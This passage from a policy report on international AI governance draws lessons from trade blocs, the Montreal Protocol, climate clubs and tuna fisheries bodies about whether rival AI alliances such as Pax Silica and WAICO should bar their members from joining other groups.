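American negotiators have written terms that make partners choose into agreements that would work without them. The best-known example is Article 32.10 of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since 2020, which concerns free-trade agreements with a "non-market country". A country counts as one if, when the three members signed the USMCA, at least one of them treated it as a non-market economy under its trade laws and none had signed a free-trade agreement with it. China meets both conditions. Vietnam does not meet the second, because Canada and Mexico had already signed a Pacific trade agreement with it.

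Under the USMCA text published by the International Trade Administration (2023), a US government agency, a member must tell the others at least three months before it starts negotiating a free trade agreement with a non-market country. It must let them review the full text no later than 30 days before it signs. If it goes ahead, the other two may end the USMCA on six months' notice and replace it with an agreement between themselves on mostly the same terms. Baker McKenzie (2026), an international law firm, describes this as a conditional exit, not a prohibition.

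A commentary in China-US Focus calls the article an "unparalleled intrusion on sovereignty" and rejects the Canadian government's defence that any member could already leave on six months' notice. The defence is legally correct, but the article also identifies in advance which act would bring the penalty, and it would leave the remaining two members with a replacement agreement almost ready to sign.

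In January 2026, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Canadian goods if Canada made a deal with China. Canada had already agreed to cut its 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars to 6.1% for up to 49,000 cars a year, and expected China to lower most of its retaliatory tariffs on Canadian farm products and seafood. Trump's Treasury secretary later explained that the threat referred to a free-trade agreement. Prime Minister Mark Carney replied that members had to give notice of such agreements and that Canada had "no intention" of pursuing one, according to Bronskill (2026).

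Article 32.10 probably doesn't explain that restraint, because Canada and China had paused their exploratory talks in January 2018, before the three countries signed the USMCA. The car deal went ahead because a limited swap of tariffs is not a free-trade agreement.

Nobody has invoked the article, and neither Canada nor Mexico has signed the kind of agreement that would allow it. The United States has instead relied on broader pressure. On 1 July it declined to renew the USMCA, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer blamed Canada's pursuit of Chinese investment (Patrick, 2026, *US won't renew North American trade pact*). The agreement stays in force until 2036, but the three governments must now review it every year until they agree to renew it. *Is Washington Rewriting the North American Trade Agreement Around China?* (Rechtschaffen, 2026) argues that these reviews give Washington recurring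 leverage to keep Chinese inputs out of North American supply chains. It also reports that Chinese investments in Mexico have stalled and that American pressure appears to have contributed to Mexico's decision in 2025 to raise tariffs on Chinese goods.

Canada resisted American pressure to choose. Talks on a separate trade deal collapsed on 21 August, and the United States put 50% tariffs on about $20 billion of Canadian goods. DW's *Tariffs spat* (2026) reports that Carney had refused to match American tariffs on China. PBS's *Carney warned about economic coercion* reports that he said wording the United States proposed late in the talks would have restricted Canada's trade deals with other countries, and that he called it "a question of sovereignty". US officials argued that the package was good for Canada, according to the law firm Steptoe's *North American trade war escalates*.

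The C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, explained the legal problem in *Why Canada Walked Away, And What to Consider for the Future*. Canada would have had to apply certain American tariffs to outsiders, breaching its agreements with the EU and Pacific countries, while still paying tariffs on the same products in the American market. In effect, the United States was asking for a customs union's common tariff without free trade among its members. *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (Mendoza, 2026) reports that the tariffs on Canada were still in place in November.

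More recent American agreements have broader clauses. Malaysia signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States in October 2025. If Malaysia enters a new free-trade or preferential economic agreement with a country that jeopardises "essential U.S. interests", and consultations fail, the United States may end the reciprocal trade agreement and restore its earlier, higher tariff. Cambodia accepted a similar clause on the same day.

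The Malaysian clause is much vaguer than Article 32.10 because it has no list of countries and no outside judge of what counts as an essential interest. There is no public sign that the United States has invoked it. The threat has also weakened, because it refers to tariffs that Trump imposed under emergency powers, and the US Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that those powers do not cover tariffs. Malaysia signed the WAICO agreement in July. This should not trigger the clause, since WAICO offers no trade preferences, but the wording leaves that judgement largely to the United States.

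### Do trade blocs help or hinder wider agreement?

An exclusive AI bloc might be a first step towards a global agreement or an obstacle to one. Economists have studied the same question about trade blocs for decades, with mixed results.

In 1993 Richard Baldwin used what he called a domino effect to explain why Austria, Finland and Sweden, which had long stayed outside the European Community, applied to join after it deepened its single market. When members of a bloc remove barriers among themselves, exporters outside lose business to rivals inside and lobby their own governments to join. Each new member makes staying out more expensive, so more governments apply. In 2012 Baldwin and Dany Jaimovich tested the idea on more than a hundred countries and found that a country was more likely to sign an agreement with a trading partner after that partner had signed with the country's competitors.

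The domino effect depends on outsiders being free to join. Canada could not join a Chinese trade agreement without risking the USMCA, and an AI exclusivity rule would put third states in a similar position. Governments that would lose too much by joining might build or strengthen a rival bloc instead.

Nuno Limão found evidence that blocs can also slow wider agreement. In a 2006 study, he looked at thousands of products on which the United States cut tariffs for all WTO members after the Uruguay Round, the global trade talks that ended in 1994. The cuts were smaller on goods that the United States already imported duty-free from preferred partners than on similar goods that it did not. Baybars Karacaovali and Limão reported a similar pattern for the EU in 2008. They estimated that the EU would have cut tariffs on the affected goods by roughly another 1.5 percentage points without its preferential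 agreements.

Limão's explanation is that large economies often give small partners trade preferences in exchange for cooperation on other matters, such as labour standards or drug control. These preferences are valuable only if other countries face higher tariffs, so the large economy has a reason to keep its general tariffs high. A bloc leader that offered access to AI chips in exchange for safety commitments would have a similar reason to restrict outsiders' access, because its offer would lose value if outsiders could easily get chips.

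Other researchers found the opposite effect elsewhere. Antoni Estevadeordal, Caroline Freund and Emanuel Ornelas studied ten Latin American countries from 1990 to 2001, industry by industry. When a country cut tariffs for a preferred partner, it tended to cut them for outsiders too. If the general tariff was 15% and the partner got free access, the general tariff later fell by about three percentage points. In 2014 Tobias Ketterer, Daniel Bernhofen and Chris Milner found a similar pattern in Canada, where tariff preferences for American goods were associated with larger cuts for all countries in the Uruguay Round.

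These results can be partly reconciled. The United States and the EU could use trade preferences to win cooperation from much smaller partners, while the Latin American countries mostly cut tariffs for their own economic reasons. Estevadeordal and colleagues also found that the helpful effect disappeared in customs unions, where a member cannot lower its external tariff alone. This is some evidence against preventing members from acting alone, but the region had few customs unions, and the countries that formed them may have differed in other ways.

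### Overlapping membership in the Pacific

Two large trade agreements in the Asia-Pacific region do not make states choose between them, and seven states belong to both. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) took effect in 2018, and the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), which includes China, took effect in 2022. The states in both are Australia, Brunei, Japan, Malaysia, New Zealand, Singapore and Vietnam.

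The CPTPP is more demanding than RCEP. Its members remove tariffs on nearly all goods and accept chapters on labour rights, the environment and state-owned companies. RCEP leaves more tariffs in place and has no chapters on those three subjects. The seven countries that belong to both have neither refused the CPTPP's stricter rules nor tried to weaken them since RCEP took effect, which suggests that overlap does not always lower standards. In 2021 China applied to join the CPTPP, though its members have not admitted China.

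This is encouraging for dual membership, but it does not prove that members comply. Vietnam promised under the CPTPP to let workers form independent organisations and has been slow to do so. RCEP membership is an unlikely cause, since the Communist Party's wish to control unions long predates RCEP. A closer comparison would need data on how well the seven shared members keep their CPTPP promises and how well members outside RCEP, such as Canada and Chile, keep theirs.

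| Arrangement | What forces a choice | What the state stands to lose | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU trade deal and Russian-led customs union | Different tariffs on the same goods | The other agreement | Armenia lost its EU deal in 2013 |
| USMCA Article 32.10 | A free-trade agreement with a non-market country | Its place in the three-way pact | Never invoked |
| US-Malaysia agreement | A new preferential deal that the US sees as a threat | Its lower tariff rate | No known use |
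| CPTPP and RCEP | Nothing | Nothing | Seven states belong to both |
| Draft Pax Silica letter | Membership of a "duplicative" initiative | Its place in Pax Silica | Status unknown |

### Tariffs are visible and safety conduct is not

Trade blocs can enforce exclusive rules because governments publish their tariffs, and an exporter who pays too much notices on the first shipment and complains. Retaliation is also easy to adjust. Russia could restrict Armenian plants in one month and fish in another, and could lift either ban the next day.

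A government can hide poor safety practice much more easily than a tariff, because no foreign company receives a bill when a developer skips a test or a ministry keeps quiet about an accident. The other members may find out only after something goes wrong. They also have fewer good ways to retaliate, because a state that withholds a warning to punish another may let the danger spread back to itself. Border carbon charges, which tax imports according to the emissions from making them, present a similar monitoring problem, since officials have to find out what happened inside a foreign factory.

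Advanced chips are the part of AI most like ordinary trade, because they cross borders, customs officers can count them, and suppliers can stop selling them. A bloc could enforce a rule about where chips go much as trade officials enforce rules about where goods were made. But to withhold chips over a broken safety promise, it would first have to discover the breach, and a ban on joining WAICO would not help it do that.

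Armenia provides a small example of safety cooperation across rival blocs. Its ageing, Soviet-designed nuclear power station at Metsamor depends on Russian fuel. In 2016, after Armenia had joined the EAEU, European nuclear regulators reviewed how well the plant would withstand events such as earthquakes. The 2017 agreement with the EU then committed both sides to cooperate on closing it safely. Armenia has since extended the plant's life, although European officials wanted it closed early, but they still got a close look at a reactor inside the rival union.

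## What do climate and ozone agreements show about rewarding members and penalising outsiders?

Trade blocs mostly use access to their markets to protect trade deals, but environmental negotiators have used it to get states to pay for something that benefits everyone, which is closer to the aim of AI safety. Members of the Montreal Protocol refused to trade ozone-damaging chemicals with outsiders, and almost every state eventually joined. Climate negotiators have never agreed on a penalty like that, but economists have modelled one in detail.

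### Nordhaus's climate club

A country that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions pays the whole cost but gets only a small share of the benefit, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Each government therefore has a reason to leave the cuts to others, which economists call free-riding. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, estimated how much difference this makes. In his simplest model, a country acting alone sets its carbon price at:

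national price = share of world output × global damage per tonne

A country with a tenth of world output would charge polluters a tenth of what their emissions cost the world. Using the actual sizes of countries, Nordhaus estimated that the average carbon price would be about 12% of the efficient level.

Ordinary treaties do little better than this in his model. If all countries are identical, a voluntary agreement is stable only with two or three members. Each new member raises the carbon price that is best for the group, so a member saves more by leaving while still benefiting from the others' cuts.

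Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and apply it at home however they like. Members penalise non-members by charging a small, uniform tariff on all imports from them. Nordhaus preferred this to a charge on the carbon in each product because most emissions come from goods and services that never cross a border. For example, the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a carbon charge on its exports would barely affect its coal plants.

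He gave the example of the United States deciding whether to join a club of high-income countries with a carbon price of $25 a tonne.

| Annual effect on the United States | If it joins | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| No tariff on outsiders | −$1.2 billion | +$7.0 billion |
| 4% tariff on outsiders | +$35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion |

The United States does better outside the club by $8.2 billion a year without the tariff, but joining is better by $44.1 billion with it. Most of this advantage comes from the tariffs that the United States would charge the remaining outsiders, so it would shrink as more countries joined. A club that included every country would depend on the threat of tariffs against any that left. Nordhaus estimated that a 2% tariff would cost the United States $10 billion a year if it were the only country outside.

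He then simulated 15 regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff.

| Carbon price per tonne | Result with no tariff | Result with a tariff |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | Nobody joins | Everyone joins at a tariff of about 2% or more |
| $50 | Nobody joins | A 5% tariff achieves over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | Nobody joins | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

At a carbon price of $100, many regions would rather pay the tariff than cut emissions, and at most tariff rates the club achieves no more than it would at $50. The cost of complying rises steeply with the carbon price, while the cost of staying out does not. An AI bloc that threatened to withhold chips could face the same limit. The threat might persuade governments to accept inexpensive safety tests, but not to delay a valuable model by a year.

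Participation also varied by region. Canada joined in 88% of the simulations that included a tariff, China in 63%, India in 53% and South Africa, whose economy produces a lot of carbon for its size, in 45%. Nordhaus also modelled the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission targets for richer countries, as a club with no tariff, and the coalition fell apart in every simulation.

### Retaliation, trade law and rival clubs

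Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate with tariffs of their own. Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane?*, dropped that assumption and found that tariffs still help to hold a club together if it is above a certain size. Below that size, retaliation makes membership less attractive than it would be without tariffs, and a world with no club is always stable. This suggests that a bloc should recruit widely before it penalises anyone. China could retaliate against an AI bloc by restricting exports of critical minerals.

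Trade law is another obstacle. Members of the World Trade Organization must generally treat each other's goods equally, and a tariff on countries outside a climate club would break that rule. Nordhaus wanted governments to amend trade law to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation against it. He also stressed the danger to the trading system and did not want governments to use such tariffs for "every worthy initiative".

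The size of the benefits depends heavily on the assumptions. When Nordhaus varied the cost of cutting emissions by a factor of three, the results changed considerably at the two higher carbon prices. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) used a fuller model of world trade and found that a club like his could achieve 33% of the best possible cut in emissions if the EU started it alone, and 68% if the EU started it with the United States and China. Bourany (2024) concluded that a club can attract more countries only by lowering its carbon tax, the same trade-off between breadth and depth that Downs and colleagues described for treaties in general.

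Iverson (2024) proposed a two-tier system to get around this problem. The United States and the EU would set a high carbon price, and other countries would have to charge a fixed fraction of that price or face tariffs. In his model, this achieves about a third of the efficient cut in emissions, roughly four and a half times the cut countries would make on their own. Iverson revised these figures after finding a calibration error, so they may change again. An AI bloc could copy this by asking less of states that only use AI than of states that build it.

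For the AI blocs, the most important assumption in Nordhaus's model is that there is only one club. He calculated that 15 regions could form rival clubs in about a trillion ways, too many for him to test, and he thought a single treaty was the more natural case for climate. A small example, with numbers invented for this report, shows how a second club could change the result. Suppose blocs A and B each impose a penalty of 6 on states outside them. Following A's strict safety rules costs a state 4, and following B's looser rules costs 1.

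| The state joins | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Neither bloc | 12 |
| A only | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| B only | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| Both | 4 + 1 = 5 |

If the state is free to choose, it joins both blocs and follows A's rules. If A bans dual membership, the state joins B, and A loses a country that was willing to follow its rules. If only A penalises outsiders, the state joins A with or without the ban. In this example, the penalty encourages safer behaviour, while the ban either adds nothing or does harm. Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO currently penalises outsiders in this way.

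### The Montreal Protocol's trade rule

The Montreal Protocol penalised outsiders by restricting trade with them. Its original trade rule, reproduced in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members from January 1990, a year after the treaty took effect. Members also agreed to list products containing those chemicals and ban imports of them from non-members, and to discourage exports to non-members of the technology for making the chemicals.

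Members were also supposed to consider banning goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains why they gave up. The main chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), were easy to find in a refrigerator, but electronics companies also used them to clean components, which left no detectable trace. In 1993 the treaty's technical experts advised that checking such goods would cost far more than it was worth. An AI bloc would face the same difficulty, because a finished product does not show whether anyone tested the model behind it.

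Paragraph 8 of Article 4 is the most important clause for the question of exclusivity. It let members keep importing from a state that had never joined if the state met the treaty's limits and reported its data. A later UNEP text counts a state as an outsider only for chemicals whose controls it has not accepted. *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023) describes the two most common ways treaties deal with non-members, which are limiting trade with an exception for compliant outsiders and requiring members to encourage outsiders to join.

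Under Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, outsiders could avoid the penalty if they followed the same rules as members, and members could join any other body. By contrast, a member could lose its place under the State Department's draft letter for belonging to another body, even if it met every other requirement.

### Why governments joined the ozone treaty

Membership grew quickly. The treaty began with 46 countries, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. It had 71 members by 1991, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. Membership reached 163 by 1997 and became universal in 2009. But the trade rule was only one of several reasons to join. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply and, after a 1990 meeting in London, money from a new Multilateral Fund. Donors set the fund at $160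 million for its first three years and added $80 million to cover India and China.

Jha and Hoffmann compared three countries in *Achieving Objectives of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, a collection of case studies for the UN's trade and development agency.

| Country | Year of joining | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 1989 | It imported all its CFCs, and its growing electronics exports used them |
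| India | 1992 | It expected money and technology; trade mattered less |
| South Korea | 1992 | It feared for its exports, though it made its own CFCs |

Thailand is the clearest case for the trade rule, because it joined before the fund existed. India is the clearest case for funding. Jha and Hoffmann suggest that South Korea's late accession shows that trade measures mattered less there than some argue. However, the treaty's list of banned products took effect in 1992, the year South Korea joined, and the country could not have joined for the money, because it initially had to pay into the fund. Its electronics exports were worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and nobody yet knew that members would drop the idea of banning goods made with CFCs.

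Statistical studies suggest that the Montreal Protocol's trade rule mattered less. If fear of lost trade had been decisive, countries would be expected to follow their largest trading partners when deciding whether to ratify, but Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, found little evidence that they did. Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, showed that emissions cuts in the late 1980s fit a model in which each country acted in its own interest, with richer countries cutting more. Sunstein (2007) points out that the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if it had acted alone.

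Substitutes also made the treaty cheaper to obey. DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, said in 1986 that alternatives could be on the market within five years, given the right incentives. Many American industries then gave up CFCs faster and more cheaply than they had predicted. But the substitutes were partly a result of the treaty. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, found that the Protocol's limits substantially increased research on alternatives. Production and use of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade.

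The OECD concluded that nobody could separate the effects of these causes, but its account of how they worked together is convincing. India and China had made clear that they would not join without money, and the fund brought them in. That left so few outsiders to trade with that almost every other country had good reason to join. A trade penalty on outsiders grows stronger with each new member, so recruiting the big holdouts with rewards may be the best way to start.

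Later research is consistent with a role for trade. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that lower trade barriers were associated with faster ratification of the Protocol's amendments. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a study of 647 agreements, found that those with provisions restricting economic activity tended to gain more amendments. Both results are correlations, and governments may put stronger provisions into treaties they already care about.

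AI has no obvious equivalent of DuPont's substitutes, although cheap and reliable safety tests would help in a similar way. The bigger difference is that the main CFC producers accepted limits on themselves before they penalised anyone else. The United States has not accepted any safety duty under Pax Silica that it could ask outsiders to match.

### Climate groups that overlap

Climate policy also gives some evidence on whether joining a weaker group makes governments neglect a stronger one. The Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate ran from 2006 to 2011. The United States, Australia, Japan, China, India and South Korea founded it, and Canada joined in 2007. The partnership set no emission targets and relied on voluntary projects with industry. Critics feared that it would give governments a respectable alternative to the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States and Australia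 had refused to ratify.

There is little evidence that the Asia-Pacific Partnership weakened its members' commitment to Kyoto. Australia ratified Kyoto in December 2007 after a change of government and stayed in the Partnership. Japan met its Kyoto target of a 6% cut, though it relied heavily on carbon absorbed by forests and on credits from abroad. Canada announced in 2011 that it would leave Kyoto, but its emissions were already far above its target before it joined the Partnership. Domestic politics explains these choices better than the Partnership does. Still, seven members are too few to rule out a small effect, and the Partnership may have made it easier for the United States to stay out of Kyoto.

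In 2022 the G7 countries, led by Germany, proposed a Climate Club that takes its name from Nordhaus's proposal but does not impose a tariff on outsiders. It opened in December 2023 with 36 members, including Indonesia and Kenya. Members work on standards for low-carbon steel and cement and on help for developing countries, but they do not have to set a common carbon price. The United States would have been hard to include in the kind of club Nordhaus described because it has no national carbon price.

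The EU has gone further by itself. Since January 2026, its border carbon charge has applied to imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers owe a charge based on the emissions from making the goods and the price in the EU's own carbon market, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. The charge does not depend on which climate bodies the exporting country has joined, although the EU exempts a few neighbours that share its carbon market or have linked their own to it.

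Nordhaus expected charges like this to do little to recruit other countries. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour estimate that even well-designed carbon border taxes would deliver only 3.4% of what ideal global carbon pricing could. Russia has challenged the EU's charge at the World Trade Organization. However, China extended its national carbon market in 2025 to steel, cement and aluminium, which the charge covers. China had planned to widen the market anyway, so it is hard to know how much the EU's policy contributed.

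The EU and China are also working together on carbon markets. In November 2025, at the COP30 climate summit in Brazil, governments endorsed a declaration on an Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets. In compliance markets, companies must by law hold permits for their emissions. The first endorsers included China, the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada and Armenia, according to Marques, writing for the summit's organisers. ICAP, a forum for governments with carbon markets, reported that 17 countries and the EU had signed up by 15 November.

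The Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets includes members from rival camps. The EU belongs to Pax Silica, China leads WAICO, and Armenia is in the Russian-led customs union. Brazil, China and the EU formally launched the coalition in Florence, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU, Brazil and China launch coalition to boost integrity*. Brazil will chair it for two years, with China and the European Commission as co-chairs, according to ChemXplore's *EU, Brazil and China launch Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets*. Full membership is open to countries with a nationwide carbon market, while regional schemes can be observers. This rule excludes the United States for now, but it is based on a country's climate policy rather than its alliances.

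The coalition's work includes methods for monitoring, reporting and verifying emissions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU, Brazil, China unite for stricter carbon controls, offsets, and emissions cuts*. The EU's charge gives both sides a reason to agree on these methods, since a Chinese steel exporter and a European official who measure emissions differently will disagree about the bill. Similarly, if an AI bloc made access to its chips depend on safety tests, outsiders would want a say in how the tests worked. The example is limited because the coalition is new and its declaration promises only to "explore options" for making carbon markets work together, according to the Salata Institute's *Harvard-MIT research shapes COP30 initiative on carbon market integration*.

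### One reporting system for rival states

These climate groups could overlap without much confusion partly because none had to collect emissions data from scratch. Governments report their emissions through the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a 1992 treaty that nearly every state has joined. Richer countries submit a yearly inventory, using common methods from the UN's climate science panel, and international experts review it.

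Reporting under the Convention continued despite serious disagreements about targets. The United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001 but kept sending its emissions inventory for more than twenty years, because the duty to report came from the Convention. If reporting had depended on accepting the Kyoto targets, other countries would probably have lost official American data in 2001.

However, universal membership does not guarantee that states report. By August 1997, only 43 of the Montreal Protocol's members had submitted data for the previous year. The United States missed its April 2025 deadline for the climate inventory, although the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, obtained the finished report through a freedom of information request and published it. A universal body is also vulnerable when a large state leaves. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the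 country's withdrawal from the Convention. Withdrawal takes effect a year after formal notice, so the United States could not leave before January 2027.

If the United States withdrew, China, India, the EU and all other members would still have to report their emissions through the same system, and the United States could return later. The main loss would be a reviewed official account of emissions from the world's second-largest emitter. Researchers could replace some of it, since fuel statistics give a good estimate of carbon dioxide and satellites can detect large methane leaks. An AI accident inside a company's network may leave nothing for outsiders to measure, so a gap in reporting by a major AI power would be much harder to fill.

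## How do fisheries bodies with overlapping members share data and enforce rules?

Tuna stocks are harder to check than a country's carbon emissions, because scientists have to estimate them from the reports of fishing fleets whose countries compete for the same fish. Governments agree how much each fleet may catch, and by what methods, through regional fisheries management organisations. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Poorly regulated squid fisheries are jeopardizing global commitments to safeguard the ocean* (2026) counts 17 of them. A government can join more than one, and the big fishing powers belong to several.

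Data sharing among fisheries bodies is probably the closest existing parallel to sharing reports of AI accidents. A tuna may cross several countries' waters and the high seas in a year, so a poor catch on one Japanese boat could mean that the stock is shrinking or only that it has moved. Similarly, a flaw in a widely used AI model might cause one small failure at a bank and another at a hospital abroad, and neither government would see a pattern. In both cases, states need reports from rivals that might prefer to keep quiet. Fishing reports are easier to check, because companies have to land and sell their catch, which gives officials a second chance to count it. An AI accident may offer no such check.

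### The five tuna bodies

Five of the organisations manage tuna, a trade worth more than $40 billion a year according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *How the International Community Regulates Fisheries Across the Ocean* (2025). Four of them each cover one area of ocean, and the fifth manages southern bluefin tuna wherever it is found. China, the EU and Japan, which pay most of the world's harmful fishing subsidies, all belong to many fisheries bodies (The Pew Charitable Trusts, 2025). The table shows full members ("yes") and cooperating non-members, a status explained below.

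| Government | Atlantic | Indian Ocean | Eastern Pacific | Western and central Pacific | Southern bluefin | Full memberships |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |
| United States | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| Taiwan | Cooperating | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
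| Indonesia | No | Yes | Cooperating | Yes | Yes | 3 |

The United States and China sit together in three of the five bodies. China and Taiwan sit together in both Pacific bodies, although Beijing does not recognise Taiwan's government. Each body covers different fish, so they are not rivals in the way the AI blocs are. A government joins several because its boats fish in several oceans.

Members send each body data on their vessels' catches, positions and fishing effort, such as the number of hooks. The Fish Stocks Agreement (1995), a treaty negotiated at the United Nations, requires its parties to collect and verify such data, share it on time and agree on a common format. In the western Pacific, scientists at the Pacific Community, a regional organisation based in New Caledonia, combine records from Chinese, American, Japanese and Taiwanese boats to estimate the size of each stock. Competing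 fleets do not see one another's logbooks. The public data leave out any area where fewer than three vessels fished, because a rival could otherwise work out where a particular captain had done well. Governments could likewise publish AI incidents without details that would identify the company.

Staff of the five bodies also share their experience of dealing with members that break the rules. IMCS Network (2026), an association of fisheries enforcement officials, lists six workshops between 2017 and 2025. The western Pacific body was moving to improve its data sharing in early December 2026, according to PINA's *WCPFC moves to strengthen global fisheries cooperation and tuna data sharing* (2026).

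A government's reports on its own fleet can be badly wrong, even in a small and friendly group. In 2006 the southern bluefin tuna body had only five members, including Australia, Japan and New Zealand. That year reviewers compared Japan's reported catches with Japanese market records, which they could do only because fish pass through markets. They found signs that Japan's fleet had taken well over 100,000 tonnes too much over two decades. Japan disputed the scale but accepted a quota about half as large as before.

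### Lists of illegal vessels

The Antarctic fisheries body, CCAMLR, set up a formal list of illegal vessels in 1997. Boats were then taking large amounts of toothfish, an expensive fish that restaurants often sell as Chilean sea bass, without permission. A member reports a ship, often with photographs from a patrol. Staff circulate a draft list, and the flag state, meaning the country where the owner registered the ship, can reply. The members then agree on a final list. From that point they must refuse the ship a fishing licence, stop their own vessels from transferring fish to or from it, and generally keep it out of their ports, according to CCAMLR's *Elimination of IUU fishing and the world's first catch document scheme*. ("IUU" stands for illegal, unreported and unregulated.)

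A ship on CCAMLR's illegal fishing list could move to another ocean, so fisheries bodies copy one another's lists. IATTC, the eastern Pacific tuna body, draws on the lists of at least seven others, according to its *IUU Vessel List 2026-2027*. The Atlantic tuna body adds a ship from another body's list unless a member objects within 30 days. Officials therefore don't have to prove the same offence again in each ocean.

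SIOFA, a fisheries body for the southern Indian Ocean, includes a ship called the Antony in its *IUU Vessels List* (2026) for supporting an already listed vessel in March 2016. SIOFA copied the entry in August 2020, more than four years after the offence, and credits four other bodies. Some bodies update their lists only once a year, so TMT's *Combined IUU Vessel List*, a free website run by a nonprofit, gathers the lists in one place and sometimes has a ship's newer name or flag.

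A flag state can also block the listing of its own vessel. In January 2020 a New Zealand patrol aircraft photographed the Russian ship Palmer in a part of the Antarctic that was closed to fishing. Russia produced tracking data that placed the ship far away. CCAMLR decides by consensus, so Russia's refusal kept the Palmer off the list. ISSF, a foundation that works with tuna companies, recommends that flag states have no part in decisions about their own vessels. An AI incident scheme would face the same problem if a government could veto warnings about its own companies.

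The lists have probably made illegal fishing harder, but they have not stopped determined owners. The Thunder, which CCAMLR listed in 2006, kept fishing for toothfish until 2015, when it sank off São Tomé after activists followed it for 110 days. Most of the fall in illegal toothfish catches happened while governments were also using catch documents and naval patrols, so it is hard to say how much of it was due to the lists.

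### Documents that follow the fish to market

Agnew found in *The illegal and unregulated fishery for toothfish in the Southern Ocean* (2000) that boats fishing outside the rules took four times as much toothfish in 1997 as the regulated fleet. CCAMLR adopted a catch document scheme in 1999 to make illegal fish harder to sell. Officials issue a document for each catch, inspectors check it when the boat lands, and exporters need further papers to send the fish abroad. Customs officers in member countries, which include the largest markets, turn away toothfish that arrives without these papers. Japan or the United States can therefore refuse a suspect cargo without having seen the boat that caught it.

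Illegal toothfish fishing has fallen by more than 95% from its peak in the mid-1990s, according to Rhys Arangio, an industry representative whom Makoni interviewed for a trade magazine. Catch documents don't account for all of this decline. France and Australia arrested 18 ships between 1997 and 1999, and in 2003 several CCAMLR members chased the Viarsa 1 for 7,200 km before catching it. The industry group COLTO credits a watchdog that publicised illegal operators, and says illegal fishing had already fallen significantly by the 1999/2000 season, too early for the documents to have had much effect. A paper in CCAMLR's archive found that trade in illegal toothfish continued two years after the scheme's adoption.

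Patrol ships can arrest foreign boats in a country's own waters, but mostly not on the high seas. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing*, tougher measures, including patrols, cut illegal fishing in Australia's subantarctic waters to nearly zero. Arangio said the remaining illegal catch, about 1,500 tonnes a year from half a dozen ships, came from the high seas. The catch documents covered both areas, so patrols probably account for much of the difference. However, illegal catches stayed low even as the price of toothfish rose from about $5 a kilogram in the mid-1990s to around $30, which made smuggling more tempting. This suggests that the documents helped prevent a revival of illegal fishing.

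The scheme's main gap was that customs officers in non-member countries that did not cooperate with it could let in toothfish that members would have refused. In 2016 CCAMLR, which then had 25 members, named 21 such countries, World Fishing & Aquaculture reported.

### Cooperating non-members

A government that cannot or does not want to join a fisheries body can often become a cooperating non-member. It promises to follow the body's rules and report its catches, and in return its boats may fish, usually within a limit. It can normally speak at meetings but not vote. Members review the status regularly and can withdraw it, so access depends on compliance rather than membership. Governments in AI alliances could copy this arrangement.

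Taiwan takes part in the Atlantic tuna body without full membership, which is closed to it for political reasons. In the mid-2000s, Japanese investigators found evidence that Taiwanese boats were reporting Atlantic bigeye tuna as catch from other oceans. In November 2005, the members cut Taiwan's bigeye limit for 2006 from about 15,000 tonnes to 4,600 tonnes. Taiwan scrapped more than a hundred large tuna boats and tightened its controls, and the members then relaxed the penalty.

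This case shows that a body can discipline a government that has no vote in it, though full members would have faced much the same penalty. A single case cannot show how well the status works on average. Taiwan responded because it had a valuable quota to lose. The 21 countries that ignored the toothfish scheme had also been offered cooperation, but most had less to lose by refusing.

### Article 8 and exclusivity

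This status is based on Article 8 of the Fish Stocks Agreement. Where a fisheries body already manages a stock, a state that fishes for it on the high seas must join the body or agree to apply its rules. A state that does neither may not have access to the fish and must not let its boats fish there.

Article 8 also bars members from shutting out a state with a "real interest" in the fishery or setting terms that discriminate against it. If governments adopted a similar rule for AI, a state where companies run powerful models could insist on joining the body that set the safety tests.

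Like the Montreal Protocol's trade rule, Article 8 makes access depend on a state's conduct. Both leave states free to join other bodies, which the draft Pax Silica letter would not allow. The duties under Article 8 concern fishing, but they are as strict as an exclusivity rule in that a state must accept them to get the benefits.

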